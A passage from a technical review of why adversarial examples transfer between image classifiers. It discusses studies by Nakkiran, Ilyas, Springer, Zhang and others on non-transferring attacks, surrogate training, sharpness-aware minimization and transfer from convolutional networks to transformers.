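As evidence that networks share these larger patterns, they tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on rebuilt CIFAR-10 images. It classified 58.3% correctly when another ordinary network had guided the rebuilding, and 79.9% when a slightly robust network had. However, rebuilding with an ordinary network leaves an image looking much more like the unrelated picture it started from. The lower score may therefore be due partly to what that picture visibly shows, and not only to the two ordinary networks using different fragile patterns.

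## Adversarial examples built not to transfer

In the mislabelled-data experiments, new networks learned something about the true classes from the perturbations made by an ordinary attack. Such perturbations also transfer. If both effects come from patterns that networks share, an attack designed not to fool other networks should give a new network nothing useful to learn. Nakkiran (2019) built such an attack in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*.

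### Fooling one network and sparing the rest

Nakkiran suspects that the gradient targeted PGD follows towards the chosen class may contain real features of that class. For example, aeroplanes usually appear against a blue background, so an attack that gets the network to label a dog as an aeroplane may also make the picture slightly bluer.

To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten extra networks, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random starting weights. If f is the network to fool, y the correct label and t the chosen wrong class, the attack searches within the budget for an image that lowers:

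L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

Lowering L(f, x, t) pushes f towards the wrong class t, and lowering the average loss keeps the other ten networks on the correct class. All the networks were ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10. Nakkiran then trained a new one that was not used in the attack and counted how often it also predicted t. The last two columns of the table come from training another network on the altered images with shifted labels, where each label is the next class in the list.

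| Budget and attack | Success on f | Transfer to a fresh network | After training: correct class on clean images | After training: next class on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 8/255, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255, Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| ℓ2 2.5, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| ℓ2 2.5, Nakkiran's attack | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

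Transfer almost disappeared, while the attack on f remained almost as effective. The fresh network was not one of the ten, so the attack must have exploited weaknesses largely specific to f, not just a gap in the ensemble.

The new network's accuracy of 2.5% is well below chance because the network learned to recognise the visible objects and give them the wrong names. The attack may have encouraged this. Keeping ten networks' predictions on the correct class could add fragile patterns of that class to the images, and the new labels then attach those patterns to the next class in the list.

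Random labels avoid this problem. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with both random and shifted labels. With random labels, a new network trained on the examples built not to transfer scored 11.3% on clean images, close to the 10% expected by chance, while one trained on ordinary PGD examples scored 62.0%. With shifted labels, the scores were 7.8% and 33.4%. A new network therefore learns almost nothing about class t from perturbations built not to transfer.

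### Defects or missing features

Nakkiran concludes that some adversarial examples are "bugs", meaning defects of one classifier that reflect nothing in the data distribution. On this view, PGD finds features, but bugs are abundant, and the search method determines which kind an attacker finds. The 98.6% success rate supports the claim that bugs are abundant in the sense that nearly every image has one within the perturbation budget, but it is little evidence of how often an ordinary attack would find one.

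Ilyas and colleagues accept that Nakkiran's examples are bugs, but say the result strengthens the link between transfer and features, because removing transfer also removed what a new network could learn. When they added the examples to their plot of five architectures, the new point fell on the trend line.

The sixth point is weaker support than it appears, because it uses different perturbations, while the original five compare architectures on the same set. Nakkiran also designed the attack to have low transfer, so only the low learnability was in doubt.

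Ilyas and colleagues respond to the suspicion that PGD only leaks a little of the target class by pointing to their shifted-label network, which predicted the correct class more often than the next one. In Nakkiran's PGD results, the correct class was predicted more often than the next class under ℓ2 (33.2% to 27.3%) but less often under ℓ∞ (23.7% to 40.4%).

The two sides disagree more about the definition of a feature than about the results. Nakkiran calls the definition used by Ilyas and colleagues vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart with the same values on all real data. For example, one can add to a robust feature a large multiple of a direction along which real images never vary. The feature's value on every real image stays the same, but a small step in that direction can now reverse it. The added term is Tanay and Griffin's tilt. It predicts nothing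 by itself, but the combined function still meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows such combinations. They answer that their network generalised to clean images, which a network trained on such perturbations would not have done. So their experiments support a narrower claim than their definition, one in which features are distinguished from defects mainly by learnability.

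Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns to learn. Each image is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each pixel, and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. A linear classifier can resist any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.9. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 was enough to fool it on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the data. Memorising the wrong labels seems to require the network's output to change steeply between very similar images.

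This is a working example of the overfitting version of the boundary account. Nakkiran did not test whether the resulting adversarial examples transfer. If they transferred between networks trained on the same wrong labels, that would show transfer can occur without any fragile pattern in the data distribution.

### How much of an ordinary perturbation is shared

An ordinary perturbation can be partly shared between networks and partly specific to one. He, Lou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, separated the two parts before Nakkiran's work appeared. They trained ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 and attacked one of them with an iterated version of FGSM. They then computed a joint perturbation against the other nine and subtracted the ordinary perturbation's projection onto it. The remainder is orthogonal to the joint perturbation and should be mostly specific to the attacked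 network.

They tested all three perturbations on five previously unused ResNet18s and repeated the procedure with DenseNet121s. The table gives the share of images whose predicted label changed, with an ℓ∞ budget of about 4/255.

| Perturbation | Attacked ResNet18 | New ResNet18s | Attacked DenseNet121 | New DenseNet121s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3% | 46.7% | 70.0% | 49.8% |
| Joint | 63.7% | 59.5% | 64.3% | 66.6% |
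| Remainder | 60.2% | 20.3% | 64.9% | 29.6% |

The remainder worked nearly as well as the full perturbation on the attacked network, but less than half as well on new ResNet18s. For the ResNet18, He and colleagues report that the ordinary perturbation typically consists of 1.319 units of the remainder and 0.386 units of the joint direction. The cosine between the ordinary and joint perturbations is therefore about 0.28, so removing the joint component leaves 96% of the ordinary perturbation's length.

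Avoiding transfer is therefore easy, as expected under the gradient-alignment account. When the angle between two networks' gradients is wide, many perturbations raise one network's loss without raising the other's. The result fits less well with a strong linear account, in which every network resembles the same linear classifier and the remainder should be small and nearly harmless.

These figures probably understate the shared part, because nine networks are too few to average out all their individual peculiarities. He and colleagues got a cleaner separation as they added networks. They also trained each network for only ten passes through the data.

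He and colleagues then isolated weaknesses specific to one architecture by taking the joint perturbation for that architecture and removing the part it shared with three others. The remainder fooled new copies of the same architecture on 37–45% of images, depending on the architecture, and the other architectures on 26–30%. Some transfer between retrained copies may therefore depend on their shared architecture, even when all the networks learn from the same data.

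### Scoring examples by their effect on retrained copies

Nakkiran's attack shows that non-transferring examples exist. Crawford and colleagues asked how often ordinary attacks produce them. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies from different random seeds and averaged the copies' output probabilities, written f̃. If the attacked network assigns class t to an adversarial example x′, made from an image x of class y, the score is:

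score = JS(f̃(x), f̃(x′)) / average JS between clean images of classes y and t

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when they are identical and largest when they have no class in common. A score of 1 means the copies respond to x and x′ as differently as they do to real images of the two classes. A score near 0 means their outputs for x and x′ barely differ. Crawford and colleagues treat high scores as evidence that the attack changed predictive patterns in the data, and they call low-scoring examples "adversarial bugs".

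They used targeted PGD with 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and scored only the examples that changed the attacked network's label. The table gives the share of these with a score below 0.05, for ResNet50s trained in three ways. A dash means they did not report that budget.

| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% | 9.2% | – |
| 3/255 | 32.3% | 8.0% | – |
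| 5/255 | 10.4% | 1.8% | 29.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 18.1% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 2.3% |

Crawford and colleagues infer that small perturbations often exploit defects and that larger ones mostly exploit features. The percentages can mislead, however, because they count only successful attacks. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 94.1% on clean images to 66.5% at 1/255 and 3.7% at 3/255. Low-scoring examples therefore rose from roughly 14% of all test images at 1/255 to 29% at 3/255, even though their share of the successful attacks fell. At 8/255 there were almost none by either measure.

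The cut-off of 0.05 is strict, so their near-absence at 8/255 does not mean that nearly every example transferred. If clean images of the two classes are almost as far apart as the measure allows, and the copies split their probability between those classes, a drop in the copies' confidence in the correct class from 95% to 92% gives a score of about 0.05. A drop to 60% gives nearly 0.4, although the copies still choose the correct class. In Nakkiran's experiment, which used a different network and fewer steps, PGD examples at 8/255 transferred only about half the time.

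A low score does not prove that an example exploits a defect, either. The perturbation may follow a shared pattern but be just too small to cross the copies' boundaries, like the smallest MNIST perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues. Enlarging the low-scoring perturbations would help to check this, because they should begin to affect the copies if they follow a shared pattern, but mostly should not if they exploit a defect peculiar to one network.

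High scores are also ambiguous, because the score counts any change in the copies' output, including one caused by general damage to the image. Testing random noise at the same budgets would give a baseline.

### What sharpness-aware training changes

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low even after a small harmful change v to its weights w:

minimise over w: average over the data of the maximum of L(w + v; x, y), for ‖v‖ ≤ ρ

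Adversarial training has the same form as SAM but changes the image instead of the weights. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, found that SAM alone makes networks more robust. In one comparison, with perturbations limited to a small ℓ2 norm of 32/255, SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 3.4% to 25.4% and clean accuracy from 76.0% to 78.7%.

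They argue that SAM favours robust features. In their simplified model, a linear classifier has one robust feature and many fragile ones, and SAM increases the robust feature's weight relative to the others. For a small weight change of size ε, the model predicts that this relative weight grows by a factor of about 1 + 2ε²/3, an increase of only 6% when ε is 0.3.

Crawford and colleagues propose instead that SAM mainly removes defects. SAM cut the share of low-scoring examples at 1/255 from 51.4% to 9.2%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it cut the share at 3/255 from 22.3% to zero. Plots of the loss around sample images showed a narrow pit around a low-scoring example and a much gentler surface around a high-scoring one.

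To test whether SAM makes the shared features more robust, they searched for the shortest perturbation that fooled a network, using gradients only from its copies. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 length was 0.38 for both ordinary and SAM-trained networks, but 1.61 for adversarially trained ones. Under direct attack at 1/255, however, the SAM-trained network had 79.1% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for the ordinary one. This favours Crawford and colleagues' explanation, since SAM helped against direct attacks without lengthening the perturbations found using the copies.

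But SAM may also make retrained copies more alike. Somepalli and colleagues found that ResNet-18s trained with SAM had slightly more similar decision regions than those trained without it. If the copies resemble the attacked network more closely, adversarial examples made for that network will affect the copies more and receive higher scores. A higher score could therefore mean either that SAM removed defects or that it made all the copies acquire the same ones.

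### Is the score circular?

Crawford and colleagues assume that an example has changed features if it substantially shifts the copies' output, and that otherwise it has mostly exploited something else. This assumption makes the claim that feature-based examples transfer nearly true by definition. No distribution of scores could count against the claim, so the proportions in the table cannot show that features cause transfer.

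They justify the assumption by citing evidence, including work by Somepalli and colleagues, that networks trained from different seeds have similar decision boundaries. But the copies also share an architecture, a training set and a training method, any of which could give them the same defect. The architecture-specific perturbations of He and colleagues make this a practical concern. The opposite mistake is also possible. If Springer and colleagues are right that networks can rely on different small parts of the same animal, an attack on a predictive part could get a low score because the four copies use other parts.

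Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that defects and features probably lie on a continuum, and that their assumption may fail where training runs vary widely. They also offer two checks that do not use the score.

One test is learnability, measured by a new network's accuracy on clean photographs. That accuracy depends on the photographs' true classes, so a defect that all the copies share but that predicts nothing should not raise it. The fall from 62.0% to 11.3% with random labels is therefore evidence that ordinary adversarial examples contain class information that Nakkiran's lack. However, the test applies to whole training sets and cannot classify individual examples. The result also doesn't directly test the low-scoring examples that ordinary PGD produces, because the non-transferring set came from an attack that used the ensemble.

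The other check uses random augmentation. During training, Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped and slightly rotated the images and varied their colours, which encourages a network to rely on patterns that survive such changes. They then applied the same changes to adversarial examples made with a budget of 16/255. The attacked network still classified 95.1% of the ordinary PGD examples as the chosen wrong class. For the non-transferring examples, that figure fell from 98.1% to 3.9%, and 85.7% returned to the correct class.

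This measurement involves only the attacked network, so it is not circular in the same way. It suggests that the non-transferring examples depend on an exact arrangement of pixels, unlike the patterns the network normally uses. Part of the result may still come from how Nakkiran's attack works. The attack has to meet its objectives for f and the ensemble together, which may restrict it to narrow regions of image space, and it favours the correct class in the other ten networks. It is therefore unsurprising that f returns to the correct class once a small rotation disrupts its peculiar response.

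Ordinary PGD examples at 3/255 would allow a fairer comparison, because about a third of them score below 0.05. Researchers could apply the augmentations to low- and high-scoring examples that fooled the attacked network with equal confidence, then train new networks on each group with random labels. If the low-scoring examples still fooled the attacked network after augmentation, and new networks learned as well from them as from the high-scoring ones, the score would not be separating defects from features.

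Even this would leave out the case that matters most for the cause of transfer, an example that transfers but doesn't help a network learn to classify clean images. The architecture-specific perturbations of He and colleagues may produce such examples, since they fool new copies of one architecture more often than they fool other designs. If a network trained on these examples with random labels had near-chance accuracy on clean images, shared architecture would explain some transfer that the score attributes to features.

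## How the surrogate's training and architecture change transfer

An attack can exploit only what the surrogate responds to, so surrogates that learn to respond to different things should produce examples that transfer differently. Adversarial training on very small perturbations makes a network a better surrogate than ordinary training does, but, puzzlingly, training on large perturbations removes much of this benefit.

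### A little adversarial training

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, used ResNet50s adversarially trained on ImageNet with ten ℓ2 budgets: 0 (ordinary training), 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. Most of these budgets are tiny. A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by less than a tenth of one 8-bit step.

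They chose 1,000 photographs, one from each class, and randomly assigned each a wrong class, so that each class was the target once. They then ran a 300-step targeted attack on each surrogate with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. They did not exclude images that the target model already misclassified, but with 1,000 classes, such an error rarely matches the assigned class by chance.

The targets included eight convolutional networks and several vision transformers. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and combines information from all of them, whereas a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first. One of the transformers, CLIP, learned to match images with short descriptions, without ImageNet labels. The table gives targeted success rates for two versions of the attack, one that lowers the usual cross-entropy loss for the chosen class and one that raises the surrogate's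 raw score for that class.

| Attack objective | Surrogate's training budget | Average of eight convolutional targets | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0 | 12.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.1 | 53.5% | 8.6% | 2.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 61.2% | 29.9% | 19.9% |
| Raw score | 0 | 43.2% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 72.6% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| Raw score | 1 | 57.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

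General damage to the images is unlikely to produce targeted transfer rates this high. Networks trained on ImageNet evidently share enough for targeted examples to transfer, so the near-total failure of targeted transfer that Liu and colleagues reported in 2016 must have come at least partly from their surrogates and attacks.

The surrogate training budget that gives the most transfer depends on the attack and the target. With the raw-score attack, transfer to all eight convolutional targets peaked at a budget of about 0.1. With cross-entropy, a budget of 1 gave more transfer than 0.1 on six of the eight. Transformers were easier to fool with examples from somewhat more robust surrogates, and success against targets adversarially trained with a budget of 3 kept rising substantially as the surrogate became more robust. Examples from the ordinary ResNet50 did not transfer to those targets at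 all, as expected under both the feature account and the boundary account.

### Shared features or fewer peculiar ones

Springer and colleagues repeat their earlier explanation that a slightly robust network relies on features that other networks share. They argue that two ordinary networks may share few features, and that a very robust network ignores many of the fragile features ordinary networks use, so adversarial examples made with it leave those features unchanged.

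They tested this by attacking the surrogate's internal representation (the outputs of its second-to-last layer) rather than its predicted class. They used ten photographs as targets and 990 others as starting points. Each attack altered a starting image until the surrogate's representation of it was close to that of one target, giving 9,900 altered images per surrogate. They then measured the cosine between a different network's representations of each altered image and its target.

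| Target network | Surrogate budget 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.284 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.321 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

The similarity rises and falls at roughly the same training budgets as targeted success. On CIFAR-10 the pattern is weaker, and the peak comes at a budget of 0.03 or 0.05 for every target. Comparisons along a row are more reliable than the absolute values, which mean little without a baseline for unrelated photographs. That baseline can differ a great deal between networks. CLIP assigned almost none of the ordinary surrogate's examples to their chosen class, despite a seemingly high similarity of 0.529.

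The result has another explanation. An attack exploits whichever sensitivities let it reach its goal most easily. In an ordinary surrogate, these may be sensitivities that no other network has, even if the surrogate also uses many features that other networks share. Slight adversarial training would then improve transfer by reducing these unshared sensitivities, without giving the network any new features. The experiment shows which features an attack changes, and these can be a small part of what two networks have in common.

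Earlier results favour this reading. He and colleagues' joint perturbations fooled new networks more often than perturbations computed on one network, so ordinary networks have more in common than an attack on any one of them shows. Either way, the peak is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the feature account. If separately trained networks used the same fragile patterns to the same extent, making the surrogate less sensitive to them should never improve transfer.

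### Smoothness against gradient similarity

In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) attribute the same peak to two properties of the surrogate that adversarial training changes in opposite directions. Their explanation does not refer to features.

One is gradient alignment, which they call gradient similarity and average over images. The other is smoothness, which they measure by σ, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, so a smaller σ means a smoother surrogate.

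Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst point within a training budget ε. Zhang and colleagues split that loss into the loss at the image itself and the extra rise caused by the perturbation. If the image sits at a local minimum of the loss, the slope there is zero and only the curvature remains:

maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ ½σε²

If the loss has zero gradient at the image, adversarial training penalises curvature, and doubling the perturbation budget ε quadruples the penalty. Zero gradient is a strong assumption. If the gradient g is nonzero, the rise in loss also includes a term of up to ε‖g‖, which is larger than the curvature term when ε is small enough. Adversarial training with a small ε therefore probably shortens the gradient as well as reducing curvature.

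Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned ResNet50s on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with three random seeds for each setting. As the adversarial training budget grew from zero, smoothness improved quickly and gradient similarity fell slowly, so transfer rose. At larger budgets the surrogates were already very smooth, but similarity kept falling, and transfer fell too.

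They support this trade-off with a modified version of the lower bound on transfer in *TRS*. Their experiments are better evidence than this bound, which again guarantees little because even the average cosines they measured between different architectures were at most about 0.2.

### Interventions that separate the two

Adversarial training changes smoothness and similarity together, so it cannot show which one matters. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried other kinds of training:

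- Label smoothing gives the correct class a target probability below 1 and divides the rest evenly among the wrong classes.
- Mixup blends pairs of training images and blends their labels in the same proportion.
- An input-gradient penalty adds the length of the loss's input gradient to the training loss.
- A Jacobian penalty does the same with the derivatives of all the class scores.
- Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) keeps the loss low under small changes to the weights.

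The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for ResNet18 surrogates and an ordinary VGG16 target. Ranges cover the weakest and strongest settings.

| Surrogate training | Smoothness compared with ordinary training | Gradient cosine with target | Untargeted transfer, 4/255 | Untargeted transfer, 8/255 | Targeted transfer, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 0.141 | 42.3% | 71.4% | 32.7% |
| Label smoothing | Better | 0.047 | 28.0–28.6% | 44.8–46.8% | 9.0–12.8% |
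| Mixup | Mostly worse | 0.035 | 15.5–26.7% | 27.6–49.1% | 5.0–13.8% |
| Input-gradient penalty | Much better | 0.139 | 55.6% | 93.2% | 62.8% |
| Jacobian penalty | Much better | 0.185 | 65.8% | 91.3% | 69.6% |
| SAM | Somewhat better | 0.196 | 64.3% | 94.1% | 65.7% |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | – | 0.219 | 70.1% | 96.6% | 77.6% |

Label smoothing most clearly separates smoothness from alignment with the target. It made the surrogate smoother but much less aligned, and transfer fell, so smoothness alone is not enough to improve transfer.

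Part of the fall in the cosine could come from how the loss is built. If p_k is the probability the network gives to class k, and z_k is its score for that class, the input gradient for an image of class y is:

∇L = Σ p_k ∇(z_k − z_y), summed over the wrong classes k

In an ordinary network, the most likely wrong class usually dominates this sum. Label smoothing makes the wrong classes nearly equally likely, so the gradient averages the pushes towards all nine. Two networks could then have different loss gradients even if they used the same features for every class. But a targeted attack mainly raises the chosen class's score relative to the correct class's, so the averaging affects it much less. Targeted transfer also fell, from 32.7% to 13% or less, so label smoothing probably also changes something more basic.

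The input-gradient penalty greatly improved smoothness but left the cosine almost unchanged, at 0.139. Untargeted transfer at 8/255 rose from 71.4% to 93.2%. If the networks used to measure the cosine and the transfer rates were trained with the same penalty strength, this suggests that smoothness helps transfer even when alignment at the original image barely changes.

Comparing SAM with the input penalties shows that neither property always matters more for transfer. On CIFAR-10, SAM gave less smooth surrogates than the input-gradient penalty but better transfer in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons and all 12 targeted ones. On ImageNette, the input-gradient penalty gave better transfer in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons and 10 of 12 targeted ones. The surrogates on the two datasets also differed in architecture and pretraining, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

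The results for targets trained with mixup are the hardest for the gradient-alignment account to explain. A mixup-trained VGG16 had a gradient cosine of 0.160 with a mixup-trained ResNet18 but only 0.038 with an ordinary ResNet18. Yet attacks made on the ordinary ResNet18 fooled the VGG16 on 69.3% of images, while attacks made on the mixup-trained ResNet18 fooled it on only 54.4%. Mixup tends to make the surrogate's loss less smooth, so an attack of many steps may soon leave the region where the two models' gradients agree.

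### How much each property explains

Zhang and colleagues also measured how strongly gradient similarity and smoothness each correlate with transfer across their surrogates. For the VGG16 target on CIFAR-10, as the perturbation budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the correlation with the transfer rate fell from 0.92 to 0.82 for similarity and rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for smoothness. Squaring the similarity correlations shows that similarity alone accounts for about 85% of the variation in transfer rate at the smaller budget and 67% at the larger one. Adding smoothness raises these shares to 92% and 89%.

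This shift is expected because the first-order formula is less reliable over longer steps. The other three CIFAR-10 targets showed the same pattern. On ImageNette, similarity remained the better predictor at every budget, and its correlation hardly changed for three of the four targets. The surrogates in each analysis are not independent, because they include several strengths and seeds of the same few training methods. The correlations may therefore overstate how well the relationship would hold for a new kind of training.

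The input penalties and SAM improve transfer, as Demontis and colleagues predicted for stronger regularisation. Large-budget adversarial training and label smoothing do not fit that prediction, because both make the loss smoother but reduce transfer. The results are also evidence against a simple linear account, in which a surrogate with a more nearly linear loss should always produce more transferable examples.

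Zhang and colleagues found that the strong augmentations with the smallest gap between training and test accuracy produced the worst surrogates. This is also a problem for the overfitting version of the boundary account, which implies that reducing overfitting should improve transfer. A proponent could answer that these augmentations also changed the training data, and Zhang and colleagues blame that change for the loss of similarity. They propose that adversarial training has the same side effect, because large perturbations move images away from the natural distribution.

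This hypothesis and the feature explanation make similar predictions about adversarial training. A network trained on heavily perturbed images learns from a different distribution, and one consequence is that it stops using fragile patterns. The results for altered labels are harder to explain as a loss of fragile patterns. Methods that change labels reduced similarity more than cutout did, although cutout hides part of each image. Label smoothing leaves every image intact, so the fragile patterns remain in the training data.

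The SAM results also help test whether SAM removes defects or only makes retrained copies more alike. SAM surrogates raised untargeted transfer at 8/255 from 71.4% to 94.1%, even though the target was an ordinary network with a different architecture. Resemblance among SAM-trained copies cannot explain that increase. The increase fits the view that SAM removes weaknesses peculiar to the surrogate, so the attack exploits weaknesses the surrogate shares with the target.

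### Optimisers, further training and distillation

The benefit of SAM can disappear if ordinary training resumes. Zhang and colleagues continued training SAM networks without SAM at a high, constant learning rate, saved several intermediate versions, and attacked them all in turn. On VGG16 at 8/255, adversarial examples made this way transferred 87.6% of the time, compared with 94.3% for those made on the single SAM network they started from. Continuing with SAM instead raised the rate to 96.9%, so attacking more networks helps only if the added ones are good surrogates.

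The choice of optimiser could affect transfer from the first update. The early alignment that BenShmuel found was stronger with the Adam optimiser than with SGD. If h is the derivative of the loss with respect to one weight and η is the learning rate, the first updates are:

- SGD: change = −ηh
- Adam: change ≈ −ηh/|h| = ±η

Adam divides each weight's derivative h by a running estimate of its size, which at the first step is |h|. Every weight with a non-zero derivative therefore moves by about the full learning rate, while SGD moves it much less when |h| is small, as it typically is. Adam's larger update dominates the random starting weights sooner. BenShmuel warns that studies of how transfer develops during training may partly measure the effects of settings such as the optimizer. The warning applies to any test of early stopping, which uses a partly trained network as the surrogate. That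 network's adversarial examples might transfer well because it has not yet acquired weaknesses that other networks do not share, or because its first updates still dominate its weights.

*Teach Me to Trick* used distillation, training a ResNet-18 student to imitate two teachers, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161. PGD examples made on the student were then tested against a GoogLeNet trained on CIFAR-10. Examples from the best student, which switched teachers every four passes through the data, fooled the GoogLeNet on 95% of images. Attacking both teachers together gave 96%, and attacking them individually gave 93% and 91%.

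These differences are small, and all the rates are close to the maximum. The perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 25 on the 0–255 scale. This is an ℓ2 length of roughly 5.4, more than ten times the budget of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The study used one target model and reported only the more accurate of two training runs. A ResNet-18 trained on the ordinary labels alone would be the proper control for testing whether distillation improved transfer or the smaller architecture was simply a good surrogate.

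Its comparison of distillation settings is more informative. Raising the temperature from 1 to 5, which spreads more of the teachers' probability to the wrong classes, made transfer worse for every attack. Mixing in the true labels with a weight of 0.3 usually helped. Label smoothing, which also softens the labels, made transfer worse in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, although it spreads probability evenly while a teacher gives more to classes that resemble the correct one.

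### From convolutional networks to transformers

Ordinary attacks on convolutional networks transfer poorly to transformers, which might suggest that the two designs have different weaknesses. The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues makes it possible to check this because it runs many attacks under one protocol, with the same 1,000 images, an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps. In the table, the surrogate is always a ResNet-50, the convolutional column gives the average for VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, and the last four columns are transformers.

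| How the example was computed | Convolutional average | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps | 29.3% | 7.5% | 11.7% | 14.4% | 15.7% |
| Gradient steps with momentum | 49.6% | 14.5% | 22.5% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
| Search for flat regions of the loss (MEF) | 93.6% | 68.4% | 80.8% | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| Surrogate fine-tuned to follow the data distribution (DRA) | 96.5% | 75.3% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 86.4% |
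| Random changes to the image during the attack (OPS) | 98.7% | 90.6% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.3% |

The target networks are the same in every row, yet the transfer rate to ViT ranges from 7.5% to 90.6%. The rates are unfiltered, so 7.5% may overstate the transfer from plain steps. Someone who had tried only plain steps could have concluded that a ResNet-50 and a ViT share almost no adversarial examples, so a low transfer rate is weak evidence that two models lack a common weakness.

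MEF's success also fits the findings on smoothness. MEF searches for adversarial examples where the surrogate's loss stays high throughout the surrounding region, so they depend less on the surrogate's fine detail. A smoother surrogate gives an ordinary attack some of the same advantage.

High untargeted rates at this budget could partly reflect general damage to the images, so targeted attacks are a better test. Two of the targeted methods in the benchmark made the ResNet-50 output the chosen class on every image. One, which compares each image with a random crop of itself, produced that class on ViT for only 0.9% of images. The other, which learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step, reached 41.5% on ViT, 75.3% on PiT, 84.3% on Swin and 93.6% on Visformer. Its rates on the three other convolutional networks were 79.4–88.6%, all lower than on Visformer.

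Transfer in the other direction, from transformers to convolutional networks, shows little sign of a barrier between the two designs. Nine methods in the benchmark used a ViT as the surrogate. For six of them, the average success rate on four convolutional networks was within five percentage points of the average on the three other transformers. The other three methods transferred better to the convolutional networks. VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 may have raised the convolutional average, since they were easy to fool in most of the tests. ResNet-50 was harder to fool than the transformer PiT for seven of the nine methods, though usually by less than ten points.

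Another method treats a transformer as a set of smaller models by adding a classifier after each of its internal blocks, so that the attack must work at several depths at once. Its examples fooled the four convolutional networks 48.9–82.7% of the time and the three other transformers 41.5–66.6% of the time. Wang, Ge and colleagues do not list results for a plain attack on a ViT, so we cannot tell from their figures how much any of these methods improved on one.

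The name of an architecture does not fully describe a surrogate. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that recent pretrained ResNets were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust than older ones. Zhang and colleagues found that augmentation had large effects on transfer, so two studies that both use "a ResNet-50" could report different transfer rates because they downloaded different weights.

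The feature account explains transfer between convolutional networks and transformers most easily, since both learn from the same photographs and can pick up some of the same patterns. Extending the architecture comparison by Ilyas and colleagues would test this explanation. A ViT trained on mislabelled adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50 should learn little about the true classes if the examples came from plain gradient steps, and much more if they came from an attack that transfers well.

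CLIP is a harder case for the account because its training objective also differed. When Springer and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet50 as the surrogate, at most 0.4% of targeted attacks succeeded on CLIP, which fits Li and colleagues' conclusion that fragile patterns are specific to one kind of training. But the rate reached 26.7% with surrogates adversarially trained with a budget of 1. At least some patterns that a small perturbation can change are therefore useful under both objectives, although attacks on an ordinary surrogate rarely exploit them.

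## Models with the same function and different internal representations

Two networks can respond to the same patterns in an image but represent them differently. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that perturbations of the input can transfer between networks whose hidden layers look unrelated, but perturbations added directly to a hidden layer transfer only if the two networks' layers are aligned.

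### A rotation that changes nothing

Suppose a network has a hidden layer with two units, and its score is the value of the first unit. A second network stores the same two values in the opposite order and takes its score from the second unit. Both networks give the same score for every image, so they share every adversarial example. But adding 1 to the first hidden unit raises the first network's score by 1 and doesn't change the second network's score.

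In the general version, a network turns an image x into a representation φ(x) with H dimensions and multiplies it by a weight vector w. The second network's representation is Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is any invertible matrix, and its weight vector is Qᵀw:

- First network: f(x) = w·φ(x)
- Second network: f̃(x) = (Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x)

Q cancels for every input, including x + r, so a perturbation r of the image has exactly the same effect on both networks. Adding a perturbation δ to the hidden layer gives a different result:

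- First network: w·φ(x) + w·δ
- Second network: w·φ(x) + w·(Qδ)

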